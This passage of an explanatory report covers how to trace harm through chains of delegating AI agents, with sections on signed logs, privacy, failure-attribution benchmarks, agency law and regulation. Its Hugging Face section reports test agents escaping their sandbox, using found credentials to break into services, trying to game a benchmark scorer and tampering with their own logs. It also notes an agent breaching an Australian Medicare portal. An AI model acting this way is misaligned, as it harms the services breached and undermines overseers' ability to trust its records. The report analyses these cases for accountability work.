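Subagents complicate this further because each sequence of records belongs to one agent identifier. Ten copies of a price-search agent that share an identifier would have to queue, since no copy can link its record until the previous record is finished. Giving each copy its own identifier removes the queue, but the operator could then omit one subagent's entire sequence without leaving a gap. An auditor would notice only if another record, such as the parent's, showed that the subagent had existed.

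### Transparency logs

To stop the agency from rewriting its whole log, someone else has to hold part of it. A transparency log does this for many companies at once. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, published the IETF's standard for such logs in June. It comes from the IETF's work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) and was written with software suppliers in mind, but it can cover other signed statements. For record A1, the steps would be:

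1. The agency signs A1, or only its hash if the text is too sensitive to share.
2. The agency's software logs in to the transparency service and submits the signed statement.
3. The service checks the signature and its own published rules for admission.
4. It adds the statement to the register in a way that makes later deletion, alteration or reordering detectable.
5. It returns a signed receipt, which anyone with the service's public key can check offline.

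The service must also show everyone the same history. If it showed the traveller one version and the airline another, they could prove it by comparing receipts.

Registration also helps with the agency's slow clock. The service records when it added A1, so A1 must have existed by then, whatever time the agency wrote in it. Figuera likewise uses the log's time to decide whether a service signed a receipt before or after someone stole its key, because a thief could write any date in the receipt.

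Attestation is therefore evidence of what produced a record, and registration shows that the record existed in a particular form by a particular time. Neither shows that the record is true or that no others are missing. According to the IETF standard, "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer." Issuers can also leave out statements that don't suit them. Following the standard's advice not to accept statements without a receipt from a trusted service makes it harder for the agency to invent a convenient record later, but doesn't recover one that it withheld.

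Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2025), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, ask on a slide, "Agent says it did X. Did it really?" A registered record establishes only the first half. The second half needs another witness, as a comparison of four ways to falsify the flight's records shows:

| What the agency does | Hash links alone | Hash links and an outside receipt | TripHelper's or the airline's own record |
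|---|---|---|---|
| Edits A1 and leaves the links | Detected | Detected | Conflicts with the edit |
| Edits A1, then recomputes and re-signs everything | Missed | Detected | Conflicts with the edit |
| Writes a false A1 at the start | Missed | Missed | Conflicts with the false record |
| Never records an action | Missed | Missed | Reveals it only if the action reached one of them |

A conflict between records doesn't show which company is lying. But if all the companies register their records promptly, the agency has to decide during the booking whether to lie, before it knows whether the traveller will complain or which detail will matter.

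A dishonest register would undo much of this protection. Emirdag acknowledges that an operator colluding with a register can fabricate, suppress or change records without being detected by people who rely on that register alone. If one company runs both, the guarantees no longer hold. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records with several services and checking that the services agree, which costs more and gives more companies information about the agent's activity.

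### What a chain reveals

The identifiers that let an investigator follow a task also let the companies involved follow it. A trace identifier links everything within one task, so a hotel and a clinic that receive the same one from agents arranging a trip can work out that the trip involved both. A permanent identifier for the traveller also links tasks months apart.

Such links prompted Flanagan to object, in December 2026, that proof of authority need not identify the person who gave it. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline normally learns only that someone looked at flights. A record of the full instruction would reveal the medical condition, the budget and the job search, and nobody in the transaction needs all three.

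The objection doesn't rule out tracing. The airline already needs the passenger's name for the ticket, but a fare-search service doesn't, and neither needs to know about the interview. Someone must still be able to find the principal if the purchase goes wrong, but not every company in the chain needs that ability.

The records can also expose company secrets. If the agency passes on its full chain, the airline can see which subcontractors the agency uses. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the trace and parent identifiers reveal the rough size and structure of the work, and that engineers already use similar data to profile accounts. A competitor could learn how the agency divides up a booking without reading any messages.

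Even encrypted records leak information. Emirdag's format leaves the agent's identifier, the time and the sequence number readable, so anyone with access to the records could estimate how busy the agency is. Sello encrypts the body of a receipt, but the header still identifies the service's key and contains the hash of the token. A reader of the public log could therefore see which services had accepted the same token, and how often.

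### Hiding the chain and recovering the principal

*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends sharing everything when the data isn't sensitive, because this is most efficient. It also notes that each link in a chain may have its own privacy concerns, so one rule for the whole chain may not work. The main ways of sharing less differ in what an investigator loses and in who must help identify the principal.

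| Remedy | What the investigator loses | Who must cooperate to recover the principal |
|---|---|---|
| A different identifier for each service | The ability to match two companies' logs directly | Whoever assigned the identifiers and kept the list |
| An opaque label at the company's boundary | The names of earlier parties | The company that created the label |
| Chain entries encrypted to an auditor | Access, unless the investigator is that auditor | The auditor who holds the key |
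| Hashes in place of content | The wording, and the principal's name if that is hashed too | The company that kept the original |
| Selective disclosure | The fields that the sender held back | The holder or issuer of the full credential |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Nearly everything except that a condition holds | The party that made the proof, or the issuer of the credential behind it |

The authorisation server might use a separate identifier for the traveller at each service, such as "u-71" at the fare-search service and "k-09" at a hotel. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest this where nobody needs to match the records. If a dispute might arise, the server has to keep a list of which identifiers belong to the traveller for at least as long as the companies keep their logs. Separate identifiers do little to prevent matching where both services have the traveller's name or card number.

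An opaque label protects the agency's suppliers. Before contacting the airline, the agency replaces "Traveller, TripHelper, agency's agent" with a single code and keeps the code's meaning only in its own store. In the flight case, however, the agency is also the suspect. Registering a hash of the meaning when it creates the code would stop the agency from naming a different customer later, but it could still refuse to reveal the meaning.

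Encrypting entries to an auditor avoids that refusal, provided the companies agree on an auditor before anything goes wrong. But if the same encrypted text accompanies every request, it acts as a shared identifier even though nobody can read it. To prevent this with ordinary encryption, each company would have to encrypt the identifier again before passing it to the next, and so would have to know it. The auditor's key would also become an attractive target, because it could decrypt every chain.

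Hashes protect long messages better than short facts. Someone who suspects that a hash conceals a whole-euro price limit below 10,000 can hash every possible limit almost instantly and see which one matches. The usual defence is to add a long random value before hashing and keep it with the original. Emirdag's format stores a hash of each redacted value but has no field for the random value. Hashing also requires an agreement on how long to keep the original.

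Selective disclosure lets the holder of a signed credential reveal some fields and withhold others. For example, a fare-search service could learn that a legitimate customer had authorised the search without learning who the customer was. Surapani and colleagues mention two existing techniques for this, SD-JWT and BBS+. They note that no standard yet covers combining disclosures from several hops into one proof while preventing a recipient from piecing the hidden parts together.

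Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting one party prove that a statement is true, for instance that a fare was within the limit, without revealing the limit or the traveller. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a prototype that ties a proof to a particular agent, request, context and policy. The paper presents the prototype as evidence that this is feasible, but doesn't show that it works across companies. Surapani and colleagues explain that delegation chains are harder than single credentials because several issuers are involved, each hop may narrow the authority, and a condition such as "cheap" can't be reduced to a range of numbers.

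*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) presents a working gateway that lets agents exchange such proofs over both MCP and A2A. Neither protocol had a place for them, so the paper proposes one. It also points out that a proof concerns the value someone committed to, which may differ from the value in the original records. Better cryptography alone doesn't solve this problem. If the agency committed to a limit of 2,000 euros, it could correctly prove that a 1,900-euro ticket was within that limit, and an investigator would still need the traveller's own record to discover the 400-euro overspend.

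For ordinary bookings, separate identifiers and an independently held list seem a better choice for now, because they need no new cryptography and an investigator knows whom to ask. How much of the chain the list must preserve is partly a legal question. Surapani and colleagues point out that the EU's GDPR requires companies to minimise personal data but doesn't specify how little information about a chain is enough to hold someone accountable for an autonomous system.

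## Working back from a harmful action to an agent and a responsible party

An investigation begins with the harm, here a charge of 1,900 euros for a business-class ticket that the traveller can't cancel. The investigator may not know how many agents took part, and some of the companies may delete their records within weeks. The table sets out six steps from the charge to a finding, using the nine invented records from the flight case. TripHelper's deployer holds records T1–T3, the agency holds A1–A4, and the airline holds L1–L2.

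| Step | What the investigator does | In the flight case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the action | Establishes what happened, when and through which account, from the service where it took effect | L2 gives the ticket, the fare and the time |
| 2. Collect both sides of each hop | Asks every company to keep its records, then compares each message sent with the message received | T3 against A1, and A4 against L1 |
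| 3. Rebuild the chain | Follows the parent identifiers back to the original request, and lists the grants separately | L2 leads back to T1; the grants are T2 and A3 |
| 4. Mark the gaps | Notes what is missing and whether it could change the result | Any later message from TripHelper to the agency |
| 5. Find the deciding step | Looks for the point after which the ticket could exceed the budget | A3, which has no price limit |
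| 6. Compare it with the authority in force | Checks what the principal permitted at that moment | T2 allowed one flight for at most 400 euros |

The action chosen in step 1 can change the answer. If the complaint is about the price, it traces back to the agency's agent, which broke an instruction. If the complaint is that the ticket is non-cancellable, no agent broke an instruction, because the traveller never asked for a cancellable one.

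In step 2, the investigator should ask companies to keep their records before asking for copies. A company can agree to keep records without disclosing anything, so this request needs less negotiation, and it stops routine deletion while the lawyers argue about the copies. After reaching T2 in step 3, the investigator should also work forwards and list everything else done under that grant, such as a hotel the agency's agent might also have booked.

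Several stories can fit the same records, as Mishra and Sharad proved for grants, so it is risky to fill a gap with the most likely one. It is safer to ask what a missing record would have to contain to change the finding. Losing the details of the agency's fare search would change little. But a message from TripHelper saying "any price is fine", sent just before the agency placed its order, would move the fault from the agency's agent to TripHelper. The investigator should therefore ask both companies for every message between the request and the order, even though the chain already looks complete.

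### Whether the permission still held

Step 6 is harder when permission changes during the task. Suppose the traveller cancelled at 10:02:20 and TripHelper passed this on at once. The agency's clock is slow, and its log puts its order to the airline at 10:01:56, apparently 24 seconds before the cancellation. The messages show how slow the clock is.

TripHelper sent its request at 10:02:11, and the agency logged its arrival at 10:01:42. A message can't arrive before it is sent, so the agency's clock was at least 29 seconds slow. The agency logged its order at 10:01:56, and the airline received it at 10:02:27, so the agency's clock was at most 31 seconds slow. If the other two companies' clocks agree, the order left between 10:02:25 and 10:02:27, five to seven seconds after the traveller cancelled.

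That still doesn't prove the agency ignored the cancellation. The investigator also needs the agency's record of when the cancellation arrived, with the time corrected in the same way, and the airline's record of whether anyone tried to stop the ticket before it went out at 10:02:31.

### Fault, authority and liability

An engineer who wants to fix the problem needs to know which agent went wrong. A bank deciding whether to reverse a payment needs to know whose permission covered it, and a customer who wants a refund needs to identify a company with a legal duty to pay. These are separate questions, and the answers can be different parties.

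| What happened | Agent that caused the failure | Whose authority it used | Who might answer in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's agent dropped the price limit | The agency's agent | The traveller's, beyond its limit, to charge the card; the agency's to place the order | The agency or TripHelper's deployer, depending on their contracts |
| A malicious web page told TripHelper to buy business class | TripHelper, misled by the page | The traveller's | The page's author, and possibly TripHelper's deployer |
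| The traveller typed 4,000 instead of 400 | None | The traveller's | Probably the traveller |
| An agent used a password that it found online | That agent | The account holder's, without consent | Probably the agent's operator |

Investigators are most likely to confuse these findings when a log contains only an account name. In the last row, that name would belong to someone who neither ran the agent nor asked it to do anything.

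### How well software finds the faulty agent

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can carry out step 5 from a log. They built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures across 127 multi-agent systems, and had people mark the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure.

Their definition of a decisive error is counterfactual. In a failed run, an agent and step are a candidate if replacing that agent's action at that step with a correct one, then letting the run continue, would make the team succeed. The decisive error is the earliest candidate. Agent accuracy is the share of failures in which a method names the marked agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step.

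*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a dataset with 126 logs from teams of agents designed by an algorithm and 58 from Magentic-One, a team designed by engineers. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a language model: showing it the whole log, asking it to judge one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contains the error. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases. For naming the exact step, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports the original accuracy as 25.5% on logs from the algorithm-designed teams and 8.8% on those from Magentic-One.

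Accuracy has improved considerably since then. In August 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* reported record step accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs. Its method represents a log as a graph of influences and works without the correct answer to the team's task. The paper also tested the older step-by-step prompt with the same model, Anthropic's Opus 5, which helps separate the effect of a better model from that of a better method.

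| Method | Algorithm-generated: step | Algorithm-generated: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Hand-crafted: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original results, 2025 | 25.5% | – | 8.8% | – |
| Step-by-step prompt with Opus 5 | 42.4% | 54.4% | 25.9% | 58.6% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs with Opus 5 | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

On the hand-crafted logs, most of the improvement in step accuracy seems to come from newer models. The graph raised step accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points on those logs, from 15 to 17 correct out of 58, but by nearly 13 points on the algorithm-generated logs.

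The choice among current models made little difference there, with step accuracy at 55.2% for Opus 5 and 54.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models may have found the same number of errors, since 69 correct answers would be 55.2% of 125 logs and 54.8% of 126.

On the hand-crafted logs, the graph method also named the right agent less often than CHIEF, the method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. CHIEF, which turns a flat log into a hierarchy of causes and effects, was right in 72.4% of cases, compared with 63.8% for the graph method, and matched its step accuracy. Both methods have to infer links between steps, and parent identifiers would have supplied some of those links.

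A method can miss the exact step and still be useful. *DeFA* (2026) ran the step-by-step prompt on all 184 logs. Across three sets of results, the prompt found the exact step in 22.3–27.2% of logs and came within three steps of it in 59.2–60.9%. In the latter cases, an investigator would have to read at most seven steps to find the error. But the investigator wouldn't know which cases those were, and in the other 40% or so would read those seven steps without finding the error.

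### What fuller logs leave open

Some attribution errors are due to incomplete traces. *Structural Baselines* notes that many datasets supply only partial traces, and that later benchmarks found that access to the full run can change the results. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a benchmark to measure attribution with fuller traces. A conversation log may include what an agent told other agents but omit the tool output it received. In the flight case, that output would show whether the agency's agent overlooked the limit or found nothing under it.

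Even a full log can't identify the one decisive error if there were several. *CatchBench* (2026) compares the main datasets, including TRAIL, in which human annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, or nearly six per trace. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore had experts label failures from more than one perspective and proposes a way of scoring methods when the answer is ambiguous.

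The flight has this problem too. The outcome would have changed if the agency's agent had kept the price limit, or if the airline's agent had asked for confirmation before selling a non-cancellable ticket at that price. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects the agency's agent because it acted earlier. That is a reasonable convention for debugging, but a court might consider the airline better placed to prevent the loss.

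A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids arguments about the cause of a failure by creating the failures deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that the error caused to fail. The label for each failure's cause therefore comes from an experiment rather than someone's reading of a log. This method makes the dataset less realistic, because a real failure may need two mistakes at different companies, neither of which would have been enough alone. *DeFA* notes that even in this dataset, some runs have several acceptable answers.

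A program can also score well without understanding the log. If the marked errors tend to come early, it will do well by always picking an early step. *Structural Baselines* identifies position as the main confound in step attribution and reports accuracy as the gain over a baseline that uses position alone. *BLADE* (2026) removes another shortcut by deleting leftover data that reveals where errors were inserted in Who&When Pro.

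These methods have a step accuracy of 29.3% on hand-crafted teams, so they can suggest where an investigator should look first, but nobody should pay compensation based on their results alone. They also rely on a single log of the whole run, which an investigator may never have when the chain crosses three companies.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An intrusion in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify an operator. Agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. One company ran all the agents and nobody had authorised them to access Hugging Face, so this wasn't a declared delegation chain. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates.

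| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | An internal OpenAI monitor raises an alert about unusual API calls |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
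| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face could identify the harmful action on its own systems, but its records didn't lead to an operator. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the whole intrusion. Scientific American quotes the company as saying that the model behind the agents was "still not known", and that the agents had carried out many thousands of actions from a large number of short-lived environments.

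OpenAI had the other half of the evidence but didn't connect it to the intrusion until four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The two companies were in contact about the incident on 17 July, but neither knew that OpenAI's records of the agents matched Hugging Face's records of the intrusion. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A shared trace identifier would have made the records easy to match, but agents that have escaped a test have no reason to send one.

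The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later analysed the events of 7–13 July at OpenAI's request. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, 700 of which later took part in the attack. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and worked out a way to obtain files, and hundreds of others were using its method within hours. Another often coordinated and assigned the work of hiding what the agents had done.

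This reconstruction doesn't trace the harm to one faulty agent or one decisive step. If the agent that found the credentials had stopped, one of the hundreds of others might have found them later. The agents also joined gradually and for different reasons, and the most common reason was curiosity about how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. They wanted to trick the scorer into accepting answers they hadn't earned.

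The agents also ran what METR and Redwood call a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The tampering was again aimed at the scorer rather than a future investigator, but a transcript that the agents could edit is poor evidence for either.

eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agents also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. Although the agents could use the accounts, no one with the authority to permit this had done so.

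OpenAI's statement settled who operated the agents, though it isn't a court's finding on liability. Outsiders still can't complete step 6 because OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Without it, readers can't compare the agents' actions with their exact instructions.

Identification took much longer in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government web portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the breach wasn't disclosed until September. According to an official release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), OpenAI informed the government. In both incidents, the operator used its own records to connect the harmful action to its agent.

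### Who answers for a human subagent

Once an investigator has found the companies involved, a court has to decide which of them must pay. Courts have long dealt with people who appoint others to do part of their work. In the United States, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises the case law in its Restatements, which aren't binding but which courts often follow.

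The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent has actual authority for an action if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it.

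Section 3.15 of the Restatement defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to perform work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. An agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. Apparent authority exists when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission.

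Suppose the traveller had hired a human travel adviser, who passed the booking to a freelancer with the traveller's consent. If the freelancer bought the 1,900-euro ticket, the traveller could hold the adviser responsible without first proving whether the adviser or the freelancer lost the price limit. The adviser would then need the records to recover the money from the freelancer.

If the adviser instead hired the freelancer on the traveller's behalf, the freelancer is a second agent of the traveller, known as a co-agent, and the adviser answers only for the adviser's own conduct, such as choosing the freelancer carelessly. A delegation record that contains only a sender, a recipient and a scope looks the same in both situations. To help with liability, the record also has to show on whose behalf the sender appointed the recipient.

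### How far the rule carries over to software

The Restatement's definition requires a person who can consent, which software can't do. Its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when the program malfunctions unexpectedly. TripHelper is therefore not an agent in law, nor is its price-search subagent a subagent. The legal chain runs from the traveller to TripHelper's deployer, then to the agency and the airline. Delegations inside one company's runtime are evidence of what that company did, but they don't add a party who could be liable.

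The rule fits much better between companies, because a company can consent, appoint others and pay damages. If TripHelper's deployer has agreed to book flights for the traveller and appoints the agency to do part of that work, the agency can be the deployer's subagent. The traveller would then claim against the deployer, the one company in the chain that the traveller has certainly dealt with.

The agency may instead be selling tickets, either for itself or on the airline's behalf, rather than working for the traveller. In that case, the deployer bought something from it and appointed nobody. A technical delegation chain shows that one agent passed work to another, but the contracts determine whether that was an appointment or a purchase, so the investigator has to read them along with the logs. The sums in the flight case are in euros, so those contracts might well fall under European law,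 which has its own rules.

Apparent authority gives companies a practical reason to put limits into tokens. Suppose the traveller gave TripHelper a token that permitted any booking and mentioned the 400 euros only in the chat. The airline could argue that it reasonably relied on the token, and the traveller might have to accept the ticket and try to recover the money from someone else. If the token included the limit in a form the airline could read, the airline could hardly claim it believed 1,900 euros was allowed.

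The Restatement also offers a way to protect the traveller's privacy by not naming them to everyone. Under section 6.02, an agent who makes a contract for a principal without identifying them is normally a party to that contract too. If the agency reserves a hotel room for an unnamed traveller, the hotel can sue the agency if the contract is broken, so it doesn't need the traveller's name. The agency can therefore keep the name private by taking on the liability itself.

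Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds that agency law and the economics of principals and agents describe the problems well, including agents that know more than their principals and agents with too much discretion. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software whose decisions are fast, numerous and hard to interpret. That objection is strongest against relying on the model itself to behave. A human freelancer may read the instructions twice for fear of losing a client, but the agency's AI agent has no such fear. The agency itself does fear losing clients, so liability can still push it to keep the limit attached to the request.

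*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In a delegation chain, a trace may correctly identify that party while the contracts make another party liable.

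### What governments ask companies to record

The EU's AI Act has the most specific logging duties, but they cover only high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers check how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

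The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

None of the three articles mentions subagents or delegation chains. An employer whose recruitment agent hires another company's agent to check references might have to keep its own log for six months, but the articles don't require the two companies to share an identifier or record who authorised the check. An ordinary flight-booking agent probably isn't high-risk, so the traveller could not rely on these duties.

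MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework applies to organisations whether they build their own agents or use third-party ones. Its suggested practices for traceability include giving each agent a unique identity, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. An investigator would also need a record of which agent created each subagent.

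The US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and invited comments from industry. The paper does not require anyone to keep records.

Australia has focused on making operators report incidents. A government review of the Medicare breach made 18 recommendations, which the government accepted in full on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's summary says they include mandatory reporting, but the recommendation it quotes only tells the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The review also calls for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. A separate parliamentary committee wants independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that the committee's final report contains more than 40 recommendations and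 proposes an AI safety regulator, but none of it is law yet.

The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also lists ten gaps in the UK's approach, including mandatory incident reporting, and liability and redress. A duty to report would help most in cases like the Medicare breach, where an agent enters a system without presenting any identifier and perhaps only its operator can recognise it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that the company would support such a duty. The dates in the Hugging Face case suggest that the reporting deadline would have to run from when an operator could have known, because for the first week OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

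## Handling cases that do not form a single recorded chain

Most tracing proposals assume that somebody declared every hop and that the hops form one line back to one principal. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), for example, defines a principal as an ordered sequence of identities, each listed with the permissions it held when it delegated, the time of the handover and an expiry period. This definition suits the flight booking, but not an agent that nobody registered, a purchase for three customers at once or an agent that copied a cheat from another agent's work. Nian and colleagues note that when an outcome comes from joint behaviour, investigators have to recover part of a network instead of a chain.

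### A subagent that nobody registered

Suppose TripHelper has an account with a second AI provider. While looking for flights, it starts a hosted agent there and gives that agent the key to a fare service. Neither company sees both ends of the exchange, so neither registers a subagent.

Liu and Yu propose that a handover between two deployers should count only if both sign it. In two of the three designs they compared, someone who stole a subagent's key could attach the subagent to any parent. The third design, which requires both signatures, rejects the false link and so protects innocent operators from blame. But an unregistered subagent has no link to check, so the rule can show only that a link is missing. Their signed limit on the number of subagents also counts only declared subagents.

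Resource limits depend less on declarations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend capping the number of subagents running at once, the rate of API calls and the use of computing resources. Undeclared subagents also make calls and use resources, so the last two caps can limit the damage they do even if nobody has identified them.

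If the fare service complains about a flood of requests, its log will show that they used TripHelper's key. The deployer can then compare the times of those requests with the times of TripHelper's calls to the provider, and the provider can check what its agent did for that account. Together, these records could show whose credential the requests used, which task was under way and probably which company's agent sent them. They may not show whether that agent started other agents.

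### Agents without a deployer

Suppose a student runs an open-source agent on a laptop and asks it to buy four concert tickets, but it buys forty. No company operates the agent, so nobody issues it an identifier, and there is no log unless the student keeps one.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues discussed such decentralised deployments in 2024 and suggested that other companies could take over part of the deployer's role. Cloud providers could ask customers running very large numbers of agents to prove that they use identifiers and logs, but this would not cover agents run on a laptop. Ticket shops and banks could require an identifier before a transaction, which would cover those agents too.

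To keep that requirement from excluding people who run their own agents, the paper suggests open-source tools for adding identifiers, and independent bodies to certify them. The suggestion is modeled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates to websites. But a Let's Encrypt certificate shows that someone controls a web address, not who they are. A certificate issued automatically to the student's agent might show only that the same key signed each request.

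A later proposal covers agents that run on a user's machine but call a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model company, or vendor, records each call against an account, but a shop that sees the agent's behaviour doesn't know which vendor or account to look for. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, connect the two sides in four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive string where the agent will read it, for instance an invented reference number in a support message.
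2. The agent passes the string to its model along with the rest of the text.
3. The authorised body gives the vendor the string and a narrow time window.
4. The vendor searches its logs and finds the session and the account.

The student would not need to have registered anything beforehand. The paper reports near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to avoid it. However, the method works only while the agent is still reading, so it can't trace a finished purchase. It identifies the account that paid for the model, which may belong to an app developer rather than the student. It also requires vendors to keep searchable logs of what their customers' agents read. To address the privacy risk, the paper proposes that vendors authenticate, limit and record each request.

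The method doesn't cover cases where the model also runs on the laptop. The shop still has a record of the account, the payment card and perhaps a delivery address, which should be enough to find a ticket buyer. An agent that only reads public pages leaves much less behind. Liu and Yu concede that their signatures don't protect an open system in which attackers can register themselves as deployers.

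### Three customers and one purchase

A purchasing service combines coffee orders from three cafés to get a bulk price. It buys 40 kilograms at 17 euros a kilogram, for a total of 680 euros.

| Café owner | Authorised | Share of the purchase | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 kg for at most 200 euros | 10 kg for 170 euros | Yes |
| Ben | 20 kg for at most 360 euros | 20 kg for 340 euros | Yes |
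| Chloe | 10 kg for at most 150 euros | 10 kg for 170 euros | No, 20 euros over |
| Total | 40 kg for at most 710 euros | 40 kg for 680 euros | Yes |

The purchase has three original principals. A record that allows only one would have to name one of the owners or the service itself. A check on the total would also not reveal Chloe's overspend, because Ana's and Ben's unused budgets cover it.

*Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) proposes a cautious rule that an action with several causes may use only the authority common to all of them. In symbols, C(*e*) ⊆ ⋂ C(*p*), where C(*e*) is the authority available to event *e*, and *p* is each event that led directly to *e*. This would stop the overspend, since the price limit common to all three owners is 15 euros per kilogram. But it would also stop the service from buying 40 kilograms at 14 euros per kilogram, because no owner authorised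 more than 20 kilograms. The paper presents the rule as sufficient to prevent permissions from being mixed improperly, but leaves open how to combine them legitimately.

*SARC* supports both "all-of" authority, where every relevant principal must approve, and "any-of" authority, where one is enough. It makes "all-of" the default because an agent that silently assumed "any-of" would act on incomplete authority. For example, the agent could pay for Chloe's coffee with only Ana's approval. *Overlaying Governance* also allows thresholds, such as two approvals out of three. These rules suit a joint decision, such as a payment that needs approval from both a manager and the finance department, whereas the café owners made three separate decisions, each covering only that owner's share.

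Checking each share against its own grant would be better. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) requires a request to name the delegation path it relies on, and doesn't let an agent gain permissions by silently combining unrelated paths. The purchasing service could treat its order as three linked requests, one per owner. Chloe's would fail, and the service would have to ask her for another 20 euros or buy 30 kilograms.

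Financial regulators solved the record-keeping part of this problem before AI agents existed. In the United States, brokers report trades to a central audit trail. According to CAT NMS Plan's *Representative Orders Deep Dive* (2019), a report on a combined order lists the identifier and date of each order in it, and the quantity included if only part of an order was used. The handbook of the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, specifies the code "AGGR" in the client field for combined orders and "PNAL" where the allocation to clients is still pending. "AGGR" doesn't identify the clients, so an investigator also needs the list of clients it stands for.

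OpenTelemetry's *Creating links between traces* describes a partial equivalent in software tracing, where links can connect one batch operation to requests from several traces. A link would show that Chloe's order was part of the purchase, but not her share or her limit. If the service also recorded three grant identifiers, with a quantity and a cost for each, an investigator could establish that the service overspent Chloe's budget and that Ana and Ben were not involved in the overspending.

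Records don't settle disagreements between principals, such as when Ana insists on organic coffee and Ben on the cheapest. The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) finds systems that tie an action to the principal who authorised it, but lists resolving conflicts among several principals as future work.

### Agents that make other agents

An agent can affect a purchase long after its own task has ended. Suppose TripHelper's deployer has an agent train a small model to choose fares, mostly on examples of non-cancellable tickets. Three months later, another travel company adopts the model, which keeps choosing non-cancellable tickets. The delegation chain for each purchase starts with that company's customer and does not include the agent that trained the model.

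The missing link concerns origin rather than authority. PROV can express it by recording that a training activity used a certain dataset and produced the model. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that activity logs could include changes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They also say that investigators may have to combine the logs of two agents if one is a continuation of the other, and that logs may have to outlast the agents.

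With such records, the travel company could find out which agent trained the model, what data it used and who authorized the training. Somebody would still have to test the model to show that the data caused the bad choices, perhaps by training another model on different examples.

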